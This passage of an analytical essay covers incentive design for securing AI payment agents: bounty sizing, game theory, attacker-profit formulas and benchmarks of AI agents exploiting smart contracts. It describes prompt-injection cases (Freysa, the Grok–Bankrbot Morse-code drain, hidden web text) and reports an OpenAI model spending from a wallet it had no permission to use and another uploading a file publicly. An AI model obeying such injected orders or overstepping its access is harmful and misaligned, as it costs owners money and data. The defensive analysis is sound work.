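# Designing incentives so that defending AI-run security systems pays better than attacking them

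## White hats, black hats and the systems they compete over

White-hat hackers look for flaws in computer systems and report them to the owners, while black-hat hackers exploit the flaws they find or sell them to someone who will. Software companies have paid outsiders for reports since the 1990s, and Google says it paid more than $17 million to 747 researchers in 2025. Both groups now work with AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan a task and software tools to carry it out. Some of the systems they search are also AI agents, with money to spend. The owners of these systems have to design good incentives as well as secure software, since anyone skilled enough to report a serious flaw is usually skilled enough to exploit it.

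Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage a $10 million fund and pay suppliers from it. The agent reads invoices and messages, works out what is due and calls a payment tool. The company has added a guardrail (a rule, filter or model that stops an AI system from taking a forbidden action). It blocks any payment to a recipient outside an approved list, and any payment above a cap unless a human signs off on it.

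People with different aims might search this arrangement for flaws. An independent researcher can earn whatever the company has promised for a report, plus a reputation that brings in more work. A thief can take up to $10 million, less whatever the company blocks or recovers. A supplier already on the approved list can go after smaller sums, for example by billing twice or quoting above the list price. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) tested 12 models as buyers with a client's money, and nine of them fell for a seller's trap at least once. Double billing and quotes above the list price made up 79% of the cases. There may also be no human thief. In *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, Grigera Naón (2026) reported that an OpenAI research model working on a trading app paid its test fees from a wallet it had no permission to use. No attacker was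 directing the model, though the tokens it took had little real-world value.

The company cannot choose who searches, but it can change what each searcher expects to gain. It sets the reward for a report and decides who may test a copy of the agent and on what terms. It can delay large payments. It can also authorise someone in advance to freeze funds (block them from moving without yet changing who owns them) or to reverse a theft by changing the record of ownership so that the money returns to the victims or to a trustee. Some of these controls belong in the agent's wallet, the software that signs its payments. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists spending caps, time limits, approved recipients, emergency revocation and human approval above a threshold, and recommends placing the hard limits as close to the wallet as possible. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), a study of organisations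 run by votes on a blockchain, points out that a waiting period gives people time to notice an unsafe action, but somebody must have the power to stop it.

### Flaws, exploits and hats

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner has forbidden. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw to take money or data or to force a forbidden action. A researcher may find a vulnerability without building an exploit, although many owners want a demonstration before they pay. The payment is called a bounty, and the owner promises it in advance to the first person who reports a valid flaw. Someone must then triage the reports, which means deciding which are valid and how serious they are.

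The terms come from Western films, where heroes wore white hats and villains wore black. A grey hat falls between the two and looks for flaws without permission, but with no settled plan to steal. In the case of the $10 million fund, a grey hat might move all the money to a new address without asking, then write to the company and offer to send it back. White hats and grey hats may use exactly the same technique as a thief, but a white hat has the owner's permission. Whether an AI agent counts as a white, grey or black hat depends on its operator's instructions and its own conduct.

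An attacker can exploit an AI guardrail without finding a flaw in its program code. Freysa was an AI agent that guarded a prize pool in a public game in November 2024. Players paid to send it messages, starting at $10 each, and 70% of the fees went into the pool. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, the winner told Freysa that its function for releasing money was the one for accepting money, and then offered a $100 donation. Freysa responded to this message, the 482nd, by calling the function and paying out $47,316.

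In May 2026, an attacker used a similar approach outside any game. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000 in tokens. The attacker first raised the permissions of Grok, an AI chatbot, by sending a membership token to its wallet, then asked it to decode a message in Morse code. The message contained a payment order, which Grok passed to Bankrbot, a second bot that could move money. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) discusses this attack alongside a mistake in which an agent named Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger all its tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, when the stranger had asked for about $320. A check on the amount and the recipient can work in both cases because it doesn't depend on how the agent came to propose the payment.

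In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) measured what such a check adds in a setting close to the company's. Members of the public competed for a real prize pool of $6,500 by trying to talk a simulated bank's AI agent into breaking its payment policy, and produced 4,371 attacks. Uchibeke then replayed the attacks against 14 models, with and without a fixed rule that compared each transfer with the policy before it went through. At the levels where the policy allowed some recipients and barred others, 140 of 76,842 trials without the rule ended in a forbidden payment, against none of 69,297 with it. With the rule in place, 25,370 payments still went through. Uchibeke's company sells this kind of check, and the zero holds for a correctly configured rule. For an owner, the more useful finding may be that two of 790 attack sessions accounted for half of the successes. Most people who try will fail,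 so an incentive scheme has to reach the few who are inventive enough to succeed.

### AI agents on both sides

An agent working for a white hat and one working for a black hat both start by reading code for flaws. The black hat's agent then writes an exploit. The system owner's agents write a patch (a correction to the program) and watch outgoing payments for signs of theft.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could detect, exploit and patch flaws, using material from 541 real attacks on blockchain programs. The best scores were 37.5% for detection, 43.7% for exploitation and 23.4% for patching. A successful patch had to stop the old attack and keep legitimate transactions working, whereas an exploit needs only one way in. The patching test also covered only programs that their owners could upgrade, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The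 top agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made $57.4 million in simulated profit over 200 cases. It cost $2.39 a case, or less than $500 in total. These were old flaws with public histories, and new code would presumably be harder to exploit, but OpenAI has since released stronger models.

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, had argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term, and that a coordinated effort could later shift the advantage to defenders. The weak patching scores fit that argument but don't settle it, because defenders' agents can do other work, such as examining each payment before the wallet signs it. In 20 trials in *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), agents built on two Claude models handled wallet tasks, some with hostile instructions hidden in the material. Most of the instructions failed, but both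 models proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a service that moves tokens between blockchains), which an automatic check blocked. The sample is tiny, but Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found real websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency.

### How a blockchain payment becomes final

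A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what. Many computers keep copies of it and must agree on every change. Whoever controls funds on it holds a private key, in effect a very long secret number, and uses it to sign transactions, such as an order to move 100 tokens to another address. Validators, the computer operators who help decide which transactions are accepted, check the signature and the balance and add the transaction to a block with others. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old payment would break every later block. On Ethereum, one of the largest networks, a block becomes final once validators holding two-thirds of the currency pledged as security have voted for it.

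After that point, nobody can be called to reverse the payment. If a thief has the key, or has persuaded an agent to use it, the validators can't tell the thief's order from a legitimate one. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules, will likewise pay an attacker who exploits a flaw in those rules. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes the typical result as "instant, irreversible fund loss".

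"Irreversible" needs some qualification, because many of these systems have built-in exceptions. A fund's owners can require signatures from, say, any three of five keyholders. A thief must then compromise three keys, but the owners also need three people to sign before they can act. Some smart contracts have a pause switch. Companies usually issue the tokens that stand for dollars, and issuers such as Tether and Circle can block an address from moving their tokens. Validators can also act together across a whole network. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites a scan of 166 blockchains in which 16 had a working function for freezing funds and another 19 could add one with fairly minor changes.

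The company with the $10 million therefore makes a security decision when it chooses what to hold. If it keeps the fund in Circle's token, Circle could block a thief's address, whereas ether, Ethereum's own currency, has no issuer that could do so.

### Moving together and moving first

Two ideas from game theory help predict how hackers will respond to the owner's choices. Suppose two white hats each have time to examine one part of the company's system. The payment code contains one flaw, with a bounty of $60,000, and the message filter contains another, with a bounty of $40,000. Anyone who examines a part will find its flaw, and if both examine the same part, each has an even chance of finding it first. If both choose the payment code, each expects $30,000, and either would do better by switching to the filter. If they split up, neither gains by switching, because the one on the payment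 code would go from $60,000 to an expected $20,000, and the one on the filter from $40,000 to an expected $30,000. Splitting up is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs.

If the company cuts the filter bounty to $25,000, the equilibrium changes, and both researchers work on the payment code while nobody reads the filter. The company shapes their competition without taking part in it, because it sets the bounties before they start.

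In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the others respond. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives a small example. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays a, which pays more than b whatever the follower does. The follower answers with c, and the leader gets 1. The leader can gain by giving up the freedom to play a. If it announces b and is bound by it, the follower prefers d and the leader gets 2. The leader does better still by committing to a coin toss between a and b, which leaves the follower indifferent between c and d. If the follower then chooses d (the usual assumption for ties), the leader averages 2.5.

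A bounty works in much the same way. Once a researcher has handed over a flaw, the company would save money by paying less. Researchers can foresee this, so the company does better if it commits beforehand to paying in full. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) combines the two ideas. The software's owner first commits to a release date and a set of bounties. White hats and black hats then choose how hard to search, and their choices form a Nash equilibrium. They race to find the same flaws, and only the first valid report earns a bounty.

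Commitment helps only if the other side can see it, a condition that *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) calls crucial. A secret plan to freeze stolen funds may recover money, but it can't deter attackers who don't know about it. However, Korzhyk and colleagues found a broad class of security games in which the defender's best commitment is also a Nash strategy, so it hardly matters whether the attacker can observe it. This result often fails when an attacker can hit several targets at once, as a black hat running many AI agents plausibly can.

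### Why the evidence comes from blockchains

Thefts on a blockchain leave a public record of the amount, the time and the receiving address. Elem and Talmon used such records to assemble 705 incidents and estimate that some on-chain intervention might have addressed about $10 billion in losses between 2016 and 2026. Researchers can also copy a blockchain as it stood before an attack and rerun the attack, since the same transactions from the same starting point always give the same result.

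Banks face the same problem but publish far less about individual thefts. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has warned of AI-assisted attacks that abuse trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). A bank knows its customers and can sometimes recall a transfer, so blockchain recovery rates are a poor guide to how much a bank would recover.

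The larger difficulty is that AI guardrails protect many things besides money. Stolen tokens can sit in a known address, where someone may be able to block them or bargain for them. After the theft from Grok's wallet, funds linked to it were "later returned or converted", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. A leaked file can't be contained this way. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes an OpenAI agent in training that uploaded a workbook to a public file-hosting service because its collaborators could not open the local copy. The owner can delete the link, but not the copies that others may have made. A harmful answer, such as instructions for making a weapon, also can't be taken back once somebody has read it. For harms of this kind, a delay helps only before release, and a freeze or reversal can't help at all, so the owner has to rely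 on finding the flaw first.

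## Working out when an attack pays

A black hat who finds a flaw in the company's payment agent must decide whether exploiting it would pay. The company can make the same calculation beforehand, and it has some influence over every term in it.

Let V be the funds within the attacker's reach, and q the chance that the exploit works. After a theft the attacker has to launder the money, which means hiding where it came from, and k is the share left once helpers and middlemen have taken their cut. The recovery share, r, is the share of V that delays, freezes or reversals keep from the attacker. L is the expected penalty, or the chance of punishment multiplied by what the punishment would cost the attacker. An attack pays if

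q × k × (1 − r) × V > L

Suppose that for the $10 million fund, q is 0.8, k is 0.7 and L is $0.5 million. These figures are invented and stay the same throughout the example. An L of $0.5 million could represent a 5% chance of a punishment that the thief would pay $10 million to avoid. If the company can recover nothing, the attacker expects to take $8 million, keep $5.6 million after laundering, and gain $5.1 million after subtracting the penalty. If the company can recover half, the expected gain drops to $2.3 million. The gain reaches zero when 1 − r equals 0.5 ÷ 5.6, so the attack stops paying once r reaches about 91%.

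That target is demanding and depends heavily on how much money is exposed. The table varies V and holds q, k and L constant.

| Funds within reach (V) | Attacker's expected gain with no recovery | Recovery share at which the attack stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | −$0.22 million | None needed |
| $1 million | $0.06 million | 11% |
| $10 million | $5.1 million | 91% |
| $100 million | $55.5 million | 99% |

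In practice k would probably fall as V rises, because large sums are harder to launder and the police would probably put more effort into a larger theft. Even so, limiting V looks easier than recovering 91% of it. V is what a thief can take before somebody stops the theft, which may be far less than the fund holds. If the wallet can't send more than $1 million a day without human approval, and somebody checks the account every day, V is about $1 million.

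A theft on Cronos, a blockchain that the exchange Crypto.com launched in 2021, shows that an attacker may keep a large sum even when r is high. According to White, in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*, an attacker inflated the price of a token and borrowed more than $75 million against it from a lending platform. About $6 million had reached Ethereum before Cronos halted, and a rollback then undid all activity on Cronos since the theft. That makes r about 92%, which would be just enough to protect the $10 million fund on the invented figures, but the attacker may still have left with most of the $6 million.

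The chance of success, q, depends on whether the target is a smart contract or an AI guardrail. An attacker can copy a blockchain and rehearse in private until the exploit works, so q may be close to 1 by the day of the theft. An AI agent may refuse a message that it accepted an hour earlier, and each failed attempt may alert the owner. But an attacker who can keep trying cheaply may not mind a low q on each attempt, and Freysa refused 481 messages before it paid out.

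The security writer Bruce Schneier has long held that "a human process is actually a security feature", and he repeated this view about AI attacks on smart contracts in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025). In the formula, a person who must approve a payment lowers q, and a person who can stop one in transit raises r. Neither has much effect on L. If no police force can reach the attacker, L is close to zero, and the attack makes a profit at any r below 100%.

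### The cost of finding a flaw

The formula leaves out the cost of the search because an attacker with a working exploit has already spent that money, whether or not they use the exploit. The cost does affect who starts looking, since a search is worthwhile if the chance of finding a flaw before anyone else, multiplied by the gain from using it, exceeds the cost of the search.

Gervais and Zhou (2025, revised January 2026) measured that cost in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, using a system named A1. A1 gives an AI model the source code of a smart contract, tools for reading the contract's current state, and a private copy of the blockchain. The model writes an exploit, gets the result of running it, and tries again, up to five times. A1 counts a success only if the model ends the test with more money than it started with, so a plausible description of a flaw does not count.

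A1 ran twice with each of six models on 36 past incidents, for a total of 432 runs costing $335. At least one model reproduced an exploit in 26 of the incidents. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of its runs at an average cost of $3.59, while the three cheapest succeeded in 15% to 18% of theirs for ten cents or less. Together the exploits took $9.33 million in simulation, but $8.59 million of that came from a single incident. Some of the contracts may have appeared in the models' training data, although A1 also succeeded on five incidents more recent than that data.

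Gervais and Zhou then worked out whether it would pay to run A1 continuously on new contracts. Their formula for the expected profit per contract is

Π = ρ × P × S × R − C

Here ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, and P is the chance that the analysis finishes before an attacker strikes. S is the model's success rate, R is the average revenue from an exploit (with revenue capped at $20,000 to limit the effect of outliers), and C is the cost of analysing one contract, including $3 for overheads. P falls as the delay before the analysis starts grows. Among the incidents that could be dated, half of the flaws had been open to attack for more than 24 days, and 83% for more than an hour.

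Gervais and Zhou's figures on the effect of delay need careful reading. The abstract compares an 86–89% chance of success for an immediate start with 6–21% after a week, but the first range is P alone, while the second is P × S, which also counts the model's failures. Measured as P × S in both cases, o3-pro's chance drops from 46.5% to 21.0%. The paper also gives two break-even points for o3-pro after a 30-day delay, one flawed contract in 1,000 in the text and six in 1,000 in a caption. Its formula supports the higher figure, because even after only a week, revenue at one in 1,000 can't exceed 0.001 × 0.21 × $20,000, or $4.20 per contract, and the analysis costs about $6 with overheads.

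### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The best-known figures in the paper come from a simpler model, in which attackers and defenders both have A1. Each side pays $3 a scan, and because the scans are equally good, each has an even chance of finding a flaw first. An attacker who finds it first takes the full value, V, while a defender who does so collects a bounty worth a share b of V. The expected profit per scan is ρV/2 − $3 for the attacker and ρbV/2 − $3 for the defender.

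If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, the attacker breaks even when V is 2 × $3 ÷ 0.001, or $6,000. Gervais and Zhou set b at 10%, so the defender breaks even at $60,000. The cost of a scan, the quality of the model and the odds of winning are the same on both sides, so the ratio between the two thresholds is 1 ÷ b and depends only on the assumed bounty share. A 20% bounty would make it fivefold, and a 5% bounty twentyfold. The ratio would be the same for human hackers with equal costs, so it isn't a finding about AI. Cheaper AI scans lower both thresholds but don't change the ratio.

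The gap could still widen over time. If one scan in 1,000 finds a flaw, a searcher spends about $3,000 per flaw. Gervais and Zhou point out that a $100,000 exploit pays for 33,000 more scans, while a $10,000 bounty pays for 3,300. If both sides reinvest their earnings, attackers soon search far more widely than defenders.

Gervais and Zhou see two ways to close the gap: raise bounties to nearly the full value of the exploit, or cut the cost of defence tenfold. The attack-profit formula suggests a third, which is to lower the attacker's expected gain. Gervais and Zhou leave this out because they assume the attacker always succeeds, launders for free, faces no penalty and loses nothing to a freeze. With the invented values of q and k from the $10 million fund, an attacker expects only 56% of V before any penalty, and the gap shrinks from tenfold to 5.6-fold. If the owner can also raise r to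 about 82%, the attacker expects 10% of V, the same as the white hat, and the gap closes without a higher bounty.

Real thefts suggest that many targets fall inside the gap. Huang and colleagues verified a profit for 539 of the attacks in *CyberChainBench*, with a median of $49,000. Under the A1 study's assumptions, an attacker would expect to profit from scanning a contract that holds that much, but a white hat who depends on bounties would not. A few enormous thefts raised the mean to $2.1 million, and at that value scanning would be worthwhile for both. But anyone can see roughly how much a contract holds before scanning it, so white hats can concentrate on the richest contracts and leave the mid-sized ones to thieves.

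### How costs and success rates have moved

The A1 study assumed that one contract in 1,000 has an exploitable flaw. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested a similar figure in work that Anthropic published in December 2025. They had AI agents attack, in simulation, 2,849 recently released contracts that had no known flaws and at least $1,000 each available to trade. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 scanned them all once for $3,476, or about $1.22 a contract, and found two new flaws, roughly one per 1,400 contracts. It may have missed others.

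The two exploits were together worth $3,694, but after the cost of the scans the profit averaged only $109 each. A white hat with the same agent and a 10% bounty would have collected about $370 and lost about $3,100 overall. Outside the simulation, an anonymous white hat rescued the funds exposed by one of the flaws. A thief used the other to take about $1,000 four days after the agent had found it.

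Xiao and colleagues also tested ten models on SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The models produced working exploits for 207. The three best models exploited 19 of the 34 contracts that were attacked after the period covered by their training data, taking $4.6 million in simulation. Successful exploits required fewer tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) over time, and the researchers estimated that an attacker could get 3.4 times as many exploits for the same computing budget as six months earlier.

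In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* reported an exploit score of 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex, against 33.3% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. The test used flaws from past audits, mostly public competitions to find flaws in code, and ran on an otherwise empty local blockchain. The audit company OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that public data of this kind includes disputed and invalid findings. In March, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* tested five agents, without hints, on 22 real thefts that had happened after the models' release. The agents produced no complete exploits in 110 pairings of agent and theft, although the best agent in a separate detection test found 65% of the flaws.

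That result was soon out of date. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had exploited all 12 contracts in a new set of thefts that postdated its training, taking $35 million in simulation. The model had eight tries at each contract and the set was small, so the results aren't strictly comparable with those of the earlier test. Still, an owner who concluded from the March paper that agents could find flaws but not exploit them would have been wrong within a few months.

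Cheng and colleagues also found that the simulated revenue of Anthropic's newest models had been doubling about every 0.7 months. This figure deserves less weight than the 12 out of 12 result because a few rich targets dominate the totals. In the 2025 study, two flaws accounted for 92% of the money from recent thefts, so the trend may largely reflect whether a model can solve one or two particular cases. The models also became much better at exploiting ordinary software. Given 898 known flaws in widely used programs and two hours for each, Mythos Preview turned 157 into working exploits, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6.

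By June 2026, cheaper models weren't far behind the leading ones at exploiting smart contracts. In CyberChainBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6% on exploitation at $0.37 a case, about seven points below the leading agent for less than a sixth of the cost. Over the 200 cases, it made a simulated profit of $44.7 million for about $74 in fees. The agents in this part of the test knew which function contained the flaw, so these costs cover writing the exploit but not finding the flaw.

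The newest results go well beyond smart contracts. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). Criminals don't seem to be far behind the laboratories. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who link new models to a rise in real attacks, with hackers becoming "AI agent babysitters".

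### Why small targets become worth attacking

For a target as large as the $10 million fund, the cost of searching hardly matters. Under the A1 assumptions, a $3 scan is worthwhile for any attacker who could gain more than $6,000 from a flaw. Requiring a gain of $6,000 instead of zero changes the 91% break-even recovery share by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

The cost of examining a contract matters a great deal for small targets. Suppose a skilled human charges $3,000 (an invented figure) to examine a contract, with the same odds as before. An attacker would pay for the work only if the contract held at least $6 million. At $3 a scan the threshold is $6,000, and at the $1.22 that Xiao and colleagues paid it is $2,440. An attacker can lower it further by running a crude filter first and using the expensive model only on contracts that look promising. Xiao and colleagues found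 no meaningful link between the complexity of an attack and the money it brought in, which depended mainly on how much the contract held. An attacker can therefore start with the largest balances and work down the list until the scans no longer pay for themselves.

A single flaw can also appear in many places. In one simulated SCONE-bench case, GPT-5 took $1.12 million by exploiting a flaw, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it also attacked other contracts with the same flaw. For an attacker who does this, V is the total held in all the contracts that share the flaw.

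This may be the more serious problem for AI guardrails. Imagine that 1,000 small firms rent the same payment agent, each with $10,000 within reach. Robbing one firm would not be worth a week of a skilled thief's time, but if a message that gets past one guardrail gets past them all, the thief could again steal $10 million. The police may also treat the thefts as 1,000 minor frauds, which would keep L low. The number of firms the thief could rob depends on how much their settings differ, and the first few losses might alert the supplier in time to protect the rest.

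One advantage of a payment agent over a smart contract is that outsiders usually can't copy it. They have to probe the live system, which costs more and may give them away. Hidden code also seems to make the work harder. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* ranks AI agents on 100 web systems without showing them any source code, and in November 2026 the leader, Claude Opus 5, had solved only 22. But the model with the lowest cost per success solved nine systems at $1.24 each, and a low success rate protects an owner less when failures cost the attacker almost nothing.

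### The case that cheap scanning helps defenders as much

Gervais and Zhou's warning that defensive scanning could become "economically unsustainable" applies to outsiders who scan other people's systems in the hope of a bounty. On a pessimistic reading of the A1 study, these bounty hunters will give up and leave the flaws for thieves to find. But an owner who finds a flaw before release avoids the whole loss, and nobody else is competing to find it yet.

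Suppose a $3 scan catches half of all flaws, one system in 1,000 has a flaw, and a thief would otherwise find it and take everything. The owner breaks even at $3 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5) = $6,000, as the attacker does in the A1 study. For the $10 million fund, where q is 0.8 and nothing is recoverable, the scan would save an expected $4,000. The owner has more at stake than the thief because the owner also loses the money that the thief loses in laundering.

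The owner's scan also makes the attackers' search less profitable. If the owner removes half of the flaws before release, ρ falls from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, and an attacker who pays $3 a scan needs targets worth $12,000 instead of $6,000. The effect should be larger when both sides use the same model, because the owner will already have removed the flaws that the attacker's model finds most easily.

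Finding a flaw early matters all the more because later repair is often impossible. Only 153 of the 541 attacked contracts in CyberChainBench were designed to let the owner replace the code. Where the owner can change the code, agents may be better at repair than at attack. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, May 2025) tested agents on 40 flaws in ordinary software for which companies had paid bounties. OpenAI's Codex agent patched 90% and exploited 32.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Three other agents, which the researchers built, had closer scores on the two tasks. The result is old, and the agents knew which flaw to fix, but it suggests that the poor patching scores on smart contracts may not carry over to other software.

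How much a scan protects an owner depends on what it misses. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, all or nearly all of the agents detected the flaws behind six of the 22 thefts, so the owners might have prevented those losses for the price of a scan. But in the larger test, the best agent found only 47.5% of known flaws, and the researchers warn of a false sense of security. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes a similar test at the audit firm Dedaub, which gave agents the code from eight real audits without the audit reports. The agents again caught some flaws and missed others. Audit firms have an interest in showing that agents miss flaws, but the independent tests also found that they do.

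Owners also have to pay for checking whether warnings are real, an expense attackers mostly avoid. An attacker can run a suspected exploit on a copy of the blockchain and discard it if it makes no money. An owner has to consider flaws that would cause harm without making anyone money, and somebody must read each warning. The A1 break-even model omits this labour, and neither EVMbench nor its re-evaluation penalises false alarms, so a $3 scan may cost the owner considerably more once the checking is included.

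An attacker can also wait for better models than the owner had when scanning the contract before release. Mythos Preview exploited one contract that every other model in the same test had failed to exploit, and an old contract that still holds money is as exposed to a new model as a new contract is. Owners therefore need to repeat the scan whenever a much stronger model appears, even if their code hasn't changed.

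## Setting the bounty for reporting a flaw

Repeated scanning will still miss some flaws, and outsiders will find some of those. A bounty must be large enough to persuade anyone who finds a flaw to report it, and to attract enough honest searchers that one of them finds it before a thief does. An amount that achieves one of these goals may not achieve the other. A $1,000 bounty might persuade an honest customer who stumbles on a flaw in the company's payment agent to report it, but few experts would spend a month looking for one at that price.

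### Making a report pay better than an attack

Someone with a working exploit against the $10 million fund can compare the expected value of an attack with that of a report. The attack is worth q × k × (1 − r) × V − L, as before. The report is worth p × B, where B is the bounty and p is the chance that the company actually pays it. Reporting pays better if

p × B > q × k × (1 − r) × V − L

If the company offers $1 million and the finder thinks there is a 90% chance of being paid, a report is worth $0.9 million. On the invented figures, an attack is worth $5.6 million × (1 − r) − $0.5 million, where r is the share the company recovers. This also equals $0.9 million when r is 75%. Without a bounty, the company would have to recover 91% to make an attack unprofitable, so the bounty lowers the target by 16 percentage points. The table gives the bounty needed at other recovery shares.

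| Recovery share (r) | Expected value of an attack | Bounty that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5.1 million | $5.7 million |
| 25% | $3.7 million | $4.1 million |
| 50% | $2.3 million | $2.6 million |
| 75% | $0.9 million | $1.0 million |

If the company recovers nothing, it would have to promise more than half of the fund as a bounty to protect the rest. It can offer a much smaller bounty by limiting how much a thief can reach. If the wallet's daily limit holds V to $1 million, an attack is worth only $60,000, and a bounty of about $67,000 matches it even with no recovery.

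The chance of payment, p, matters as much as the size of the bounty. If finders think the company pays only half the time, the $1 million bounty is worth $0.5 million to them, and r has to reach 82%. Finders may doubt they will be paid because someone else may have already reported the flaw, or because the company may call it minor. *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) also notes that the company wants to see the exploit before paying, while the finder wants to be paid before revealing it. Clear rules on severity and a record of prompt payment raise p, and probably cost less than a larger bounty.

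Many finders would never steal the money and need no bounty to stay honest. The condition is meant for the least scrupulous person the company hopes to persuade. A bounty that meets it may still be too small for that person if the company is known to pay thieves for returning what they took, because such payments make an attack more valuable.

### Ten per cent of the funds at risk

Blockchain projects often set their highest bounty at about 10% of the funds at risk. Immunefi, a platform that hosts bounty programmes for these projects, is the best-known promoter of this rule. It has charged its clients a commission on the bounties they pay, so it earns more when bounties are larger. White hats also benefit from a generous rule, while the projects that pay would prefer a smaller percentage. The A1 study assumed the 10% figure, so its results aren't evidence for the rule.

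For the $10 million fund, the rule gives the $1 million bounty used above, which works if the recovery share, r, is at least 75%. This minimum changes with the size of the fund because the expected penalty, L, stays at $0.5 million in the example.

| Funds within reach (V) | Bounty at 10% | Recovery share at which reporting pays as well |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | None needed |
| $10 million | $1 million | 75% |
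| $100 million | $10 million | 83% |

A bounty set at the same percentage for every fund is more than enough for a small fund but too little for a large one, unless the owner can recover most of what a thief takes. A project that can reliably freeze stolen funds can pay less than 10%, while one with no way to recover them may need to pay several times as much.

Still, the rule has practical advantages. Anyone can work out the bounty from a smart contract's balance, and the owner can commit to a percentage before knowing which flaw will be found. The calculation is less clear for an AI agent, since "funds at risk" could mean the whole $10 million or the $1 million that could be stolen before somebody notices. If the daily limit holds, the second reading is better, and a bounty of $100,000 is enough.

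### The race to find a flaw first

The discussion so far has assumed that someone has already found the flaw. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) models the search for flaws as a race between white hats and black hats, in which a software company sets the bounty for the white hats.

The company faces n expert white hats and m black hats, who all look for severe flaws. A separate group of less skilled white hats looks only for minor ones. The company announces a release date and a bounty for each kind of flaw, and the hackers then simultaneously decide how hard to search. Gal-Or and colleagues solve the game backwards, working out how the hackers would respond to any bounty and then which bounty is best for the company.

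If all the searchers for severe flaws work equally hard, each has a chance of 1 in n + m of being first. Anyone who works harder than the others improves on that:

chance of being first = (1 + own effort − average effort of the others) ÷ (n + m)

Let K be the chance that a severe flaw remains in the released software. A white hat who finds it first gets the bounty, B, and a gain in reputation worth g. A black hat who finds it first expects to make W by exploiting or selling it. The cost of searching rises with the square of the effort, and c_w and c_b measure how costly it is for white hats and black hats. Their expected payoffs are

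White hat: K × (chance of being first) × (B + g) − c_w × effort² ÷ 2

Black hat: K × (chance of being first) × W − c_b × effort² ÷ 2

Each hacker adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. A white hat's effort then equals K × (B + g) ÷ ((n + m) × c_w), and a black hat's equals K × W ÷ ((n + m) × c_b). Each hacker therefore searches harder when the prize is larger and less when there are more competitors.

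The company's profit is the value of releasing the software minus the expected cost of its flaws. If D is what the company loses when a black hat gets there first, severe flaws cost it

K × (chance that a black hat is first × D + chance that a white hat is first × B)

Minor flaws add smaller costs of their own, which don't affect the severe bounty.

In a hypothetical case, three white hats and two black hats are searching for a flaw, and K is 50%. An attack would earn a black hat $1 million and cost the company $5 million. Searching costs each person $100,000 × effort², and reputation has no value.

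| Bounty | Each white hat's effort | Each black hat's effort | Chance that a black hat is first | Company's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 55% | $1.375 million |
| $200,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 52% | $1.348 million |
| $600,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 46% | $1.312 million |
| $1 million | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | $1.300 million |
| $1.4 million | 0.7 | 0.5 | 34% | $1.312 million |

The bounty lowers the black hats' success because the white hats search harder and win more often. It doesn't discourage the black hats, whose effort stays at 0.5 throughout because, in the simple formula for the chance of being first, rivals' effort doesn't change what an extra hour of searching is worth. Oyama and colleagues rejected the formula for this reason and used an alternative from the same model, in which each person's chance depends on the ratio of their own effort to their rivals'.

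The table also shows why the company stops at $1 million. A higher bounty would prevent some more attacks, but the company would also pay more for every flaw that white hats would have reported anyway. Even the best bounty saves the company only $75,000, or about 5% of the expected cost. The true saving may be larger, because the simple formula gives white hats a 45% chance of being first even when they make no effort.

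For the general case, Gal-Or and colleagues derive the best bounty as

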